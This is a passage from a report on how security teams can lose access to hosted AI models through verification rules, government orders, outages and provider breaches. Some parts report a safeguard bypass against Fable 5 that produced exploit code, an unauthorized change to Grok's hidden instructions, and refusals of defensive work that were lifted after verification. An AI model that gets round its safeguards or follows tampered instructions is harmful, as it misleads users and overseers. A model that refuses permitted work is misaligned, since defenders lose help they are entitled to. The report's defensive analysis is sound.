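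Login rules can also cut off a tool. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant multi-factor login, such as a hardware key that won't work on a fake website. It will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves. An unattended alert tool that still uses a long-lived key could lose its special access that day. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement, in which a program gets short-lived credentials through the organization's own identity system.

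The rules change quickly. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set one target of seven business days for all applications, but Anthropic has since replaced that with separate targets for each tier. A response plan that copies the program's rules can be out of date within weeks.

### What users report

AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher's newsletter, gives the clearest account of what approval changes. In spring 2026, the researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain a worm that had hijacked a password manager's software. Claude Code refused and linked to the verification program. The researcher applied at noon, got approval at 3:27 p.m. and asked essentially the same question. This time, Claude Code explained which secrets the worm collected and how it sent them out.

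This is one person's experience under older rules, and the question was reconstructed from memory. The researcher also had published work that Anthropic could check. Still, Claude Code refused the kind of analysis defenders need, then answered after the approval, with no other change reported.

Most complaints about OpenAI's program are about getting or regaining access. In the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user describes losing access on July 7, 2026, after their paid plan ended. The user subscribed again and submitted the same identity documents, but verification kept failing, and support staff said they couldn't override the result. Several others reported similar trouble, and some had moved to Claude. In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher couldn't get verified even though OpenAI had approved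 a teammate.

People whose verification works have little reason to post in these threads, so the complaints can't show how common the problem is. Most of the complaints also come from individuals, and companies go through a different process. The threads do show that regaining approval can be harder than getting it the first time, and that a team can't assume support staff will fix a problem during an incident.

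### Is an exception process a fallback?

Verified access can't serve as a fallback for three of the four kinds of loss, because it only changes how a provider treats requests to its own models. If the provider has an outage, verified customers lose access too. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June. After a break-in at the provider, a verified account is no safer to use than any other.

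Verified access also takes too long to arrange in the middle of an attack. A company that applied for Defense Access on the first day of an attack like the five-day one on Hugging Face would get approval on about the third day if Anthropic met its two-day target. Anthropic can approve applications much faster, as it did for AppSec Santa, but a team can't count on that.

The case for verification is much stronger for refusals. Verification requires little beyond some paperwork and stricter login rules, and the team keeps its usual models and tools. Even a partial reduction in refusals would save a lot of time on work that is very slow by hand. In the earlier incident response example, refusals made the job take 2.7 times as long. By the same formula, if verification cut the refused share from 18.9% to 5%, the job would take 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45 times as long. The 5% is an assumption, since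 neither company has published a refusal rate for approved users doing this work.

Verified access is worth having, but it doesn't replace a second model. A team approved by two providers can send work to one if the other refuses a request or goes offline, as some of the frustrated OpenAI users did. The team would still need an internet connection to use either, and both may refuse the same material.

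### What to have ready before an incident

A team that wants to rely on verified access needs to do most of the work on a quiet day:

- **Approval:** Get Blue or Defense Access for the exact account that responders will use, and apply for a higher tier only if the team writes exploits or attacks its own systems. If an outside firm handles incidents, ask it to show that its approval covers client work.
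- **Data:** Have the legal department decide in advance which logs and malware samples the team may send, and whether the provider may keep them.
- **Settings:** Switch access on for everyone who might be on call, including night and weekend staff. Make sure an administrator who can change the settings is always reachable.
- **Automated tools:** Choose a model that the team's tier covers, request the right access setting explicitly and replace long-lived API keys before December 15.
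- **Spare access:** Register a second hardware key, store the recovery keys safely and check when paid plans expire.

The team then needs to test all of this with a log and a malware sample from an old incident, using the same account, model and software it would use in an emergency. This suits a SOC better than the test OpenAI suggests, which is to ask a model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Writing an exploit is closer to red-team work than to incident response, and OpenAI cautions that a refusal doesn't prove the access is missing. The team should record every refusal and repeat the test whenever the model, the login method or the program's rules change.

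## Can a government or a company cut defenders off by decision?

Both governments and companies can cut defenders off. The US government's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off even the vetted security organizations in Project Glasswing. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each withheld services because of where a customer is or who owns it.

### The June order

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

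After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its order on Friday, June 12. The order immediately barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so someone typing questions into Claude could switch to Opus 4.8. For automated tools, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to check model names, routing rules and fallback settings, because a tool might still be calling a suspended model through a vendor or a cloud platform. Tools that automatically adopt the newest model were especially exposed.

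The order came three days after Fable 5 launched, so few teams can have built much on it. The same order six months later would probably have disrupted far more work.

Access came back in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, but not yet to foreign Glasswing partners. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was then still working to restore it to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so teams that used it through those platforms may have waited longer.

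When defenders got Fable 5 back, it also refused more requests than before. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The argument over the order

The government said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that concerns about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the order. But the link to China rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

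The government had some reason to worry, because anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic replied that nobody had got that far. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also objected to the process, because the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

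Many security experts took Anthropic's side. On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos, Abdine and colleagues, 2026), in which the signers asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, and the number soon approached 150. The signers argued that a model must be able to recognize insecure code to write secure code. They also said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so the order would hurt defenders and do little to stop attackers. They wanted any future rules to rest on scientific tests and give companies time to fix a problem.

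Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said the letter's statements contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders couldn't get Mythos anyway. He had a point about the contradiction. The signers couldn't easily argue both that other models could do the same work as Fable 5 and that losing it was dangerous, because defenders could then switch with little loss.

Stamos was more precise in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said Fable 5 couldn't find every security bug in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. If that is right, ordinary security teams could have done much of their work with Opus or GPT-5.5, and Glasswing partners had more to lose. Even those partners presumably still had Mythos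 Preview, since Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models.

Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic or from people who agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, is at least a partial exception, since she had seen Amazon's findings herself. She wrote that they involved prompts meant to support defensive work, not mass exploitation. The government later lifted the order after Anthropic blocked one technique and made some promises, which also fits a narrow problem better than a grave one.

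### What Anthropic promised

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

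Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company says it will give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, going by Anthropic's account of the tests. An agreed scale might make another sudden order less likely, but it wouldn't bind the government.

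The government can also limit access without an order. In late June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. According to Bove, who cites Politico, the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Customers may find such requests harder to plan around because there is no published decision to read or challenge.

### How export controls reach people at home

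Export controls let a government require a license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and recently extended them to advanced computer chips. Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known US use of these powers on a particular frontier model. Chinese models carry this risk too, since China proposed controls on some of its own AI technology in October.

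The controls can also apply inside the United States. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A hospital in Ohio could therefore break the rules if a Canadian analyst on its security team used a controlled model. Greenberg Traurig warns that the analyst wouldn't have to open the model directly, because an internal tool or an AI agent could pass the request along.

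Customers got no notice because the law doesn't require any. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind Commerce's export controls, exempts decisions made under it from that requirement and from the usual court review of agency decisions. If Commerce relied on that law in June, Anthropic could have applied for a license or argued that the order was unconstitutional, but its customers had no obvious way to challenge it.

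A future order might shut foreign defenders out for longer. Anthropic shut out Americans only because it couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A provider that had already checked its users' nationality could cut off only the foreign ones, and American customers would have less reason to press for a quick reversal.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

In a separate dispute, the US government cut off its own access to Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. In fall 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but wouldn't allow the model to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

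On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California points out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

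At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The formal notices, dated March 3, were narrower. They covered work for the Defense Department and left contractors free to use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide for contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, citing the court's opinion, that the department's chief information officer ordered staff on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made September 2 the final deadline.

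Contractors might not have that long. Mayer Brown warned that using Claude on some defense contracts might already break their terms, even if nobody had told the contractor to stop. Under one standard clause, a contractor that finds a banned product in its defense work has three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan to deal with it. Its security team would have to search its vendors' products as well as its own tools, which is hard to do in three days without an up-to-date list.

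Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26 and struck it down on August 27. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found the wider ban on contractors' dealings with the company illegal. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

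The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On April 8, the judges refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, and on September 25 they upheld it 2–1. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

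The two courts interpreted different definitions of a supply-chain risk. The law in the California case refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it denies the government a function. The majority in Washington held that motive doesn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A defense contractor that moves from Claude to another hosted model could have to move again.

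The judges also considered whether Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. Lin found it undisputed that the company has no back door into copies running on national security systems. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". Similarly, any team that keeps a copy of a model beyond its provider's reach can go on using it after a dispute, but the copy will become outdated.

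### Earlier cut-offs of ordinary software

Governments and companies were cutting off hosted services before AI models became important to defenders. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

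Many people took this as proof that Washington could shut down an international institution through its software supplier. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected. Khan could lose his account while the court kept its service, so the case is good evidence that sanctions can cut off one person but weak evidence that they can cut off an entire organization.

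Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft, did lose services as an organization. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and its access to Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting software. Reuters reported that Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on July 28 and that Microsoft had restored the services by July 30. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Checking the law in the customer's and the supplier's home countries wouldn't have been enough to predict the suspension, because Microsoft acted over European sanctions.

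Nayara also complained that it couldn't reach its own data. A security team can limit that damage by storing its prompts, case notes and records of AI-assisted investigations on its own systems, so that it still has the evidence it gathered if it loses access to the model.

### Bans by country and ownership

AI companies also decide for themselves which countries they serve. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would start blocking their API access on July 9, about two weeks later. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, no matter where the customer operates. Anthropic argued that governments there could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

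A security team in London can lose Claude under an ownership rule because of who its parent company is, even if the team has broken no rules. A takeover could have the same effect. A firm with owners in several countries should check whether such a rule applies to it before it signs a contract and again before any sale.

### Limits on topics and on future models

Some restrictions cover one subject rather than a whole model. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from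 helping develop new attacks.

Most security operations centers will hardly notice, but teams that test encryption software may get more refusals and can't yet study the weaknesses for themselves. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs.

A court could also limit defenders' access to new models. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. If they won, the ruling would probably affect mainly future models, not those that security teams already use.

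### Notice, scope, duration and remedy

| Case | Notice | What customers lost | How long | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | None | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer | 19 days for Fable 5 | Talks between Anthropic and the government |
| Pentagon designation | Up to 180 days inside the department; possibly none for contractors | Claude in Defense Department work | Since March 2026, still in force | Lawsuits, with a request for rehearing pending |
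| International Criminal Court | Unclear; Microsoft says it was in contact with the court | One official's email account | Open-ended | The official changed provider |
| Nayara Energy | None, according to Nayara | Company email and Teams | About eight days | The customer sued |
| OpenAI's 2024 block | About two weeks | API access from unsupported countries | Open-ended | None, short of a change in policy |
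| Anthropic's ownership rule | Varies; a takeover may give months of warning | All Claude services | As long as the ownership lasts | A change of owner |

None of these remedies would help during an attack. The attack on Hugging Face lasted five days, and even Nayara, which recovered fastest, waited about eight days. Courts can take much longer. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passed more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled on whether the designation was legal.

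Nayara is also the only customer in these cases that regained its service by going to court. After the June order, customers depended on Anthropic to negotiate for them. A contract can require a provider to give notice of its own decisions and to return the customer's data, but it can't require the provider to defy a government.

The right fallback depends on the scope of the decision. When an order covers only a provider's newest models, a team can move to an older one if it has kept its tools working with that model. A ban based on nationality or ownership can close off every model from that provider. A second American provider may not help a foreign team, because the same government could restrict both.

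## What if hosted models go down, or the provider is breached?

Hosted AI services go down frequently, but most outages end within hours, so a team can often wait for service to return. Breaches at a provider seem to be much rarer, but they are harder to handle because the service may appear to work as usual.

### How often hosted models go down

Providers publish an uptime figure, the share of the past 90 days in which a service was working. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the Claude API on June 10, and the figure had risen to 99.46% by August 26. OpenAI's uptime was higher, especially for its APIs, according to the early September figures in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

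| Service | 90 days to | Uptime | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | June 10 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | August 26 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Claude website (claude.ai) | June 10 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| Claude website (claude.ai) | August 26 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| ChatGPT | Early September | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | Early September | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

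The April figure comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), which calls it substandard for business software. Anthropic's separate service for government customers did much better, with 99.92% availability in June and 100% in August, so heavy load or frequent changes may cause many of the main service's failures.

An individual team can face much longer disruptions than these figures suggest. OpenAI's figure for its APIs allows for only 1.3 hours of downtime in 90 days. But on July 23, within those 90 days, some users got errors from the API and other products over a period of nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI presumably counts a failure that affects only some users as a fraction of an outage.

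User complaints suggest that AI apps are being disrupted much more often. The measurement company Ookla counted the days on which an AI app drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Across four major apps, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Some of the rise may be due to growth in users, since the same fault draws more complaints when more people use the app.

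Single outages usually last between half an hour and several hours. IsAIDownNow, an independent outage tracker, recorded ChatGPT problems lasting 4 hours and 24 minutes on November 25 in *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). The tracker's durations can overstate how long a service was down. Its *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) lists a 115-hour incident, but Claude was not down for that whole time. The incident began when some new users couldn't sign up through Apple on the iPhone app, and other faults followed before the tracker closed it.

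At 99.5% uptime, a team would lose access to AI for an average of 36 minutes during a five-day attack like the one on Hugging Face. Most teams would have no outage, and a few would lose access for several hours. Outages at a single provider are therefore a smaller worry during an attack than refusals.

Two studies used cloud companies' internal records to examine why AI services fail. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, day-to-day operations and the software that runs the model. It recommends more automatic switching to capacity that still works, which helps only if that capacity doesn't depend on whatever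 failed.

### Failures that hit several services at once

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several supposedly independent systems at once. The most obvious way to risk one is to rely on two products from the same provider. On November 23, errors affected Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models together for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Switching to an older Claude model worked after the June order but would probably have failed this time.

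OpenAI had a similar failure on July 25, when one faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Four days earlier, a supplier's unintended maintenance had briefly stopped people from logging in. OpenAI says that users already signed in could continue and that API requests still worked. A SOC's automated tools would have kept running during that outage, but an analyst starting a shift might have been locked out.

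Copies of a model in different parts of the world can also fail together. On March 9 and 10, 2026, GPT-5.2 became less available on Microsoft's Azure cloud in seven regions, including Australia, South Korea, Norway and the central United States. The problem lasted about 20 hours, according to Pingoru's *Microsoft Foundry (Azure AI) incident* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's notice. The regions were all running the same model on the same company's platform, though they don't share a building or a power grid.

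Competing providers may also share suppliers. On October 20, 2025, a fault in a database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted services for about 15 hours. The AI search service Perplexity and the messaging app Signal both went down, so a team could have lost an AI tool and a way to coordinate its response on the same morning. On November 18, a faulty file spread through the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, and the worst of the disruption lasted about three hours.

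It is harder to say what happened on September 3, 2026, when Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all failed. Anthropic's main incident ran from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and OpenAI's from 14:58 to 16:55, so the two overlapped for 78 minutes. Grok was down for 3 hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. *AI* (2026), a notice from Duke University's IT office, tracked problems with Claude, OpenAI and any other application that relied on OpenAI's models.

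Many news outlets blamed an Azure region in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck found no record of a failure there in Microsoft's incident history, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. The overlap could be a coincidence. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July, so some will coincide with another company's.

Physical attacks can also defeat plans that rely on a spare data center. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged infrastructure at a third in Bahrain. AWS expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Cloud companies divide each region into zones, separate data centers that act as backups for one another. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes knocked out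 two of the UAE's three zones at once, so customers' standard recovery plans failed. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

These were failures of general cloud services, not of a particular AI model. But a security tool that ran in the UAE region could have stopped working even if its model was still running in Europe.

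### How much a second provider helps

A service with 99.5% uptime is down for 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 43.8 hours. If two such services fail independently, both are down at once 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from causes that take down both. Those causes account for 4.38 hours a year. The other nine tenths will still overlap by chance, for 0.0045 × 0.0045 × 8,760 = 0.18 hours, or about 11 minutes. In total, the two services are down together for about 4.6 hours a year, 21 times as long as if their outages were independent.

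| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two services down together | Three services down together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes a year | 4 seconds a year |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 25% | 11.1 hours | 11.0 hours |

*Each service has 99.5% uptime, and a common cause takes down all of them.*

A second provider is well worth having, even if some outages affect both. If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, a second provider cuts the time without any hosted model from 44 hours a year to under five. A third would cut only about 11 minutes more, while halving the shared downtime would cut more than two hours. A team with two providers should therefore look for what they have in common before it pays for a third.

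The tenth is an assumption, but a plausible one. The main part of the Cloudflare failure and the September 3 overlap total about four and a half hours in less than ten months. That total is probably too high for a typical SOC, because both events left some users unaffected. Tools that use an API may also have had less trouble than people using the websites.

Shared parts are hard to find because, as Notebookcheck points out, outsiders can hardly tell which infrastructure an AI service uses. A business customer can at least ask each provider, and each vendor whose product contains a model, which companies supply its cloud servers, network protection and login system. The team's own equipment is worth checking too, because if the SOC reaches two providers through one internet connection or one piece of routing software, a failure there cuts off both.

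### When one provider's users crowd another

An outage at one provider can overload another, even if they have no suppliers in common, because customers move between them. Suppose two providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and half its users move to the other, the second provider's load rises to 105% of capacity. If the failed provider is three times as large, the same overload occurs when only a sixth of its users move.

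OpenAI caused an overload like this in its own service on July 14. OpenAI said a traffic routing change sent too many web users to a small part of its capacity, and some couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes.

There is less evidence that an outage at one company causes a surge at another. eWeek noted that on September 3, Google's Gemini was the only one of the four big services without an official outage, but its users complained of slow and failed responses. People switching from ChatGPT and Claude may have caused this, though Google hadn't confirmed any widespread problem. Gemini drew only about 500 reports on the outage site Downdetector, while reports for ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States.

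Automatic retries can make a surge worse. A tool that retries each failed request three times can send four times its normal traffic to a service that is already overloaded. It's better for the tool to wait longer after each failure and to randomize the wait, so that thousands of copies don't retry at the same moment. Some providers sell reserved capacity, which gives a customer some protection from surges in other customers' demand. A team without it should expect its second provider to be slow during a major outage, and should send only urgent work there.

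Switching back too soon is also risky. In the July 23 incident, a supplier's failed network maintenance cut off traffic to one region. OpenAI's services recovered after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defenses against floods of traffic caused a second disruption, and full recovery took another three hours. A team that had moved its investigation elsewhere would have done better to leave it there for the afternoon.

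### Breaches in which the service keeps working

A hosted model can keep running while an intruder is inside the provider's systems. The intruder may be able to read what customers send and use any access the provider has to customers' systems. With deeper access, the intruder could also change the model's answers.

AI providers have already leaked customer data. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. A security team's chats might describe flaws it hasn't fixed or a break-in it is still investigating.

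Customers may not hear about a breach for weeks. Mixpanel, a company that analyzed visits to OpenAI's API website, noticed an intruder on November 9, 2025 and gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on November 25. The data included some API customers' names and email addresses but no prompts or keys. If the intruder had taken keys, they would have had more than two weeks to use them.

One person can change a model's answers for everybody. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's hidden instructions without authorization. Users noticed because the answers were so strange, but they would have had much more trouble spotting a change that made a model treat one attacker's internet address as harmless.

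Attackers can also target connectors, the software that lets an AI tool read from or act in other systems. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product made by Salesloft. They used the tokens to copy customer records from more than 700 organizations that had connected Drift to Salesforce, a sales and support platform. One of the victims, Cloudflare, found 104 of its own access tokens in the copied records and replaced them. The organizations were exposed because they had given a vendor's product lasting access to their data, even though they had made no obvious mistake in their own networks.

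Stolen keys to an AI account can be costly too, as OpenCode's customers found in October. But a key that gives software access to the SOC's log database or email is usually more dangerous than one that only lets someone use a model at the team's expense.

Some companies cut off a suspicious tool before they know what has gone wrong. In November 2026, the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Deribit removed the keys that connected customers' accounts to SignalPlus, an outside trading tool. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had warned of a possible security problem, but nobody had confirmed its cause or extent, according to *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning* (Smith, 2026). Defenders would face much the same decision if their AI provider might have been breached. Reconnecting after a false alarm takes a few hours of work, while leaving a stolen key active can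 be far more expensive.

### How an attacker used Binance's own AI tool

Binance had good reason to be cautious, because attackers had stolen about $6.3 billion from it days earlier. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team. In September, they used a fake job interview to get into a colleague's computer.

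On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. The theft came nine days later. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on October 30, said the company had suspended deposits and withdrawals and revoked the authorization the thieves had used. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reported that the company later rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials.

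It isn't clear how much the AI tool contributed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were all traditional and "None of it required a model." He did consider the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool new.

A SOC's assistant may be able to search every log, read staff email and lock accounts, and an intruder who takes it over may get the same powers, wherever the model runs. The intruder could also read the team's notes and see which alerts the team had closed. A team can limit the damage by letting the assistant read only what it needs for a task and having a person approve any action that changes a system.

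The June episode also shows why replacing passwords isn't enough after a leak. Binance could cancel the engineer's credentials, but the attackers would still know what they had learned. A security team has the same problem with anything it has sent to an AI provider that is breached.

### What to do after a breach, in order

A team may have to act before it knows whether a provider has suffered an outage or a break-in. After the strikes in the Gulf, AWS took nearly 36 hours from its first report of trouble to describe the damage publicly, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Signs of a break-in include unexplained charges, unfamiliar keys on the account, logins from strange places and a sudden change in the model's answers. If any appear, the team should treat the event as a breach until someone shows otherwise.

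1. **Disconnect.** Block traffic to the provider at the edge of the team's own network, and stop every AI agent and vendor product that uses it. Turn off automatic reconnection as well. Keep the team's own records of what it sent and received, because the next steps depend on them. The team can then move to its fallback model.

2. **Revoke keys.** Start with the keys that let the provider or its connectors into the team's systems, such as the log database, email and ticketing software. Cancel them in those systems and not through the provider's website, which the intruder may control. Then replace the keys the team uses to call the model, along with any passwords that staff or tools have pasted into a request.

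3. **Work out what the intruder could have seen.** The provider's retention period gives a starting point. If it is 30 days, as for Fable 5, an intruder might reach at least a month of requests. Deal first with whatever would help an attacker immediately, such as unfixed flaws and the details of a current investigation. If the team has no record of what it sent, it has to assume the worst. The legal department will need the same list to decide whom to notify.

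4. **Recheck past answers.** Go back to the earliest date on which the intruder could have had access. Alerts that the AI closed as harmless come first. Run them through another model, and have a person review those that involve the most important machines. The team should also check any code, detection rules or account changes that came from the AI.

5. **Set conditions for reconnecting.** The provider should explain how the intruder got in and what it has fixed, preferably with confirmation from an outside investigator. The team then issues new keys, tests the model and starts with work that isn't sensitive. One named person should make the decision, so that an impatient colleague doesn't switch the service back on.

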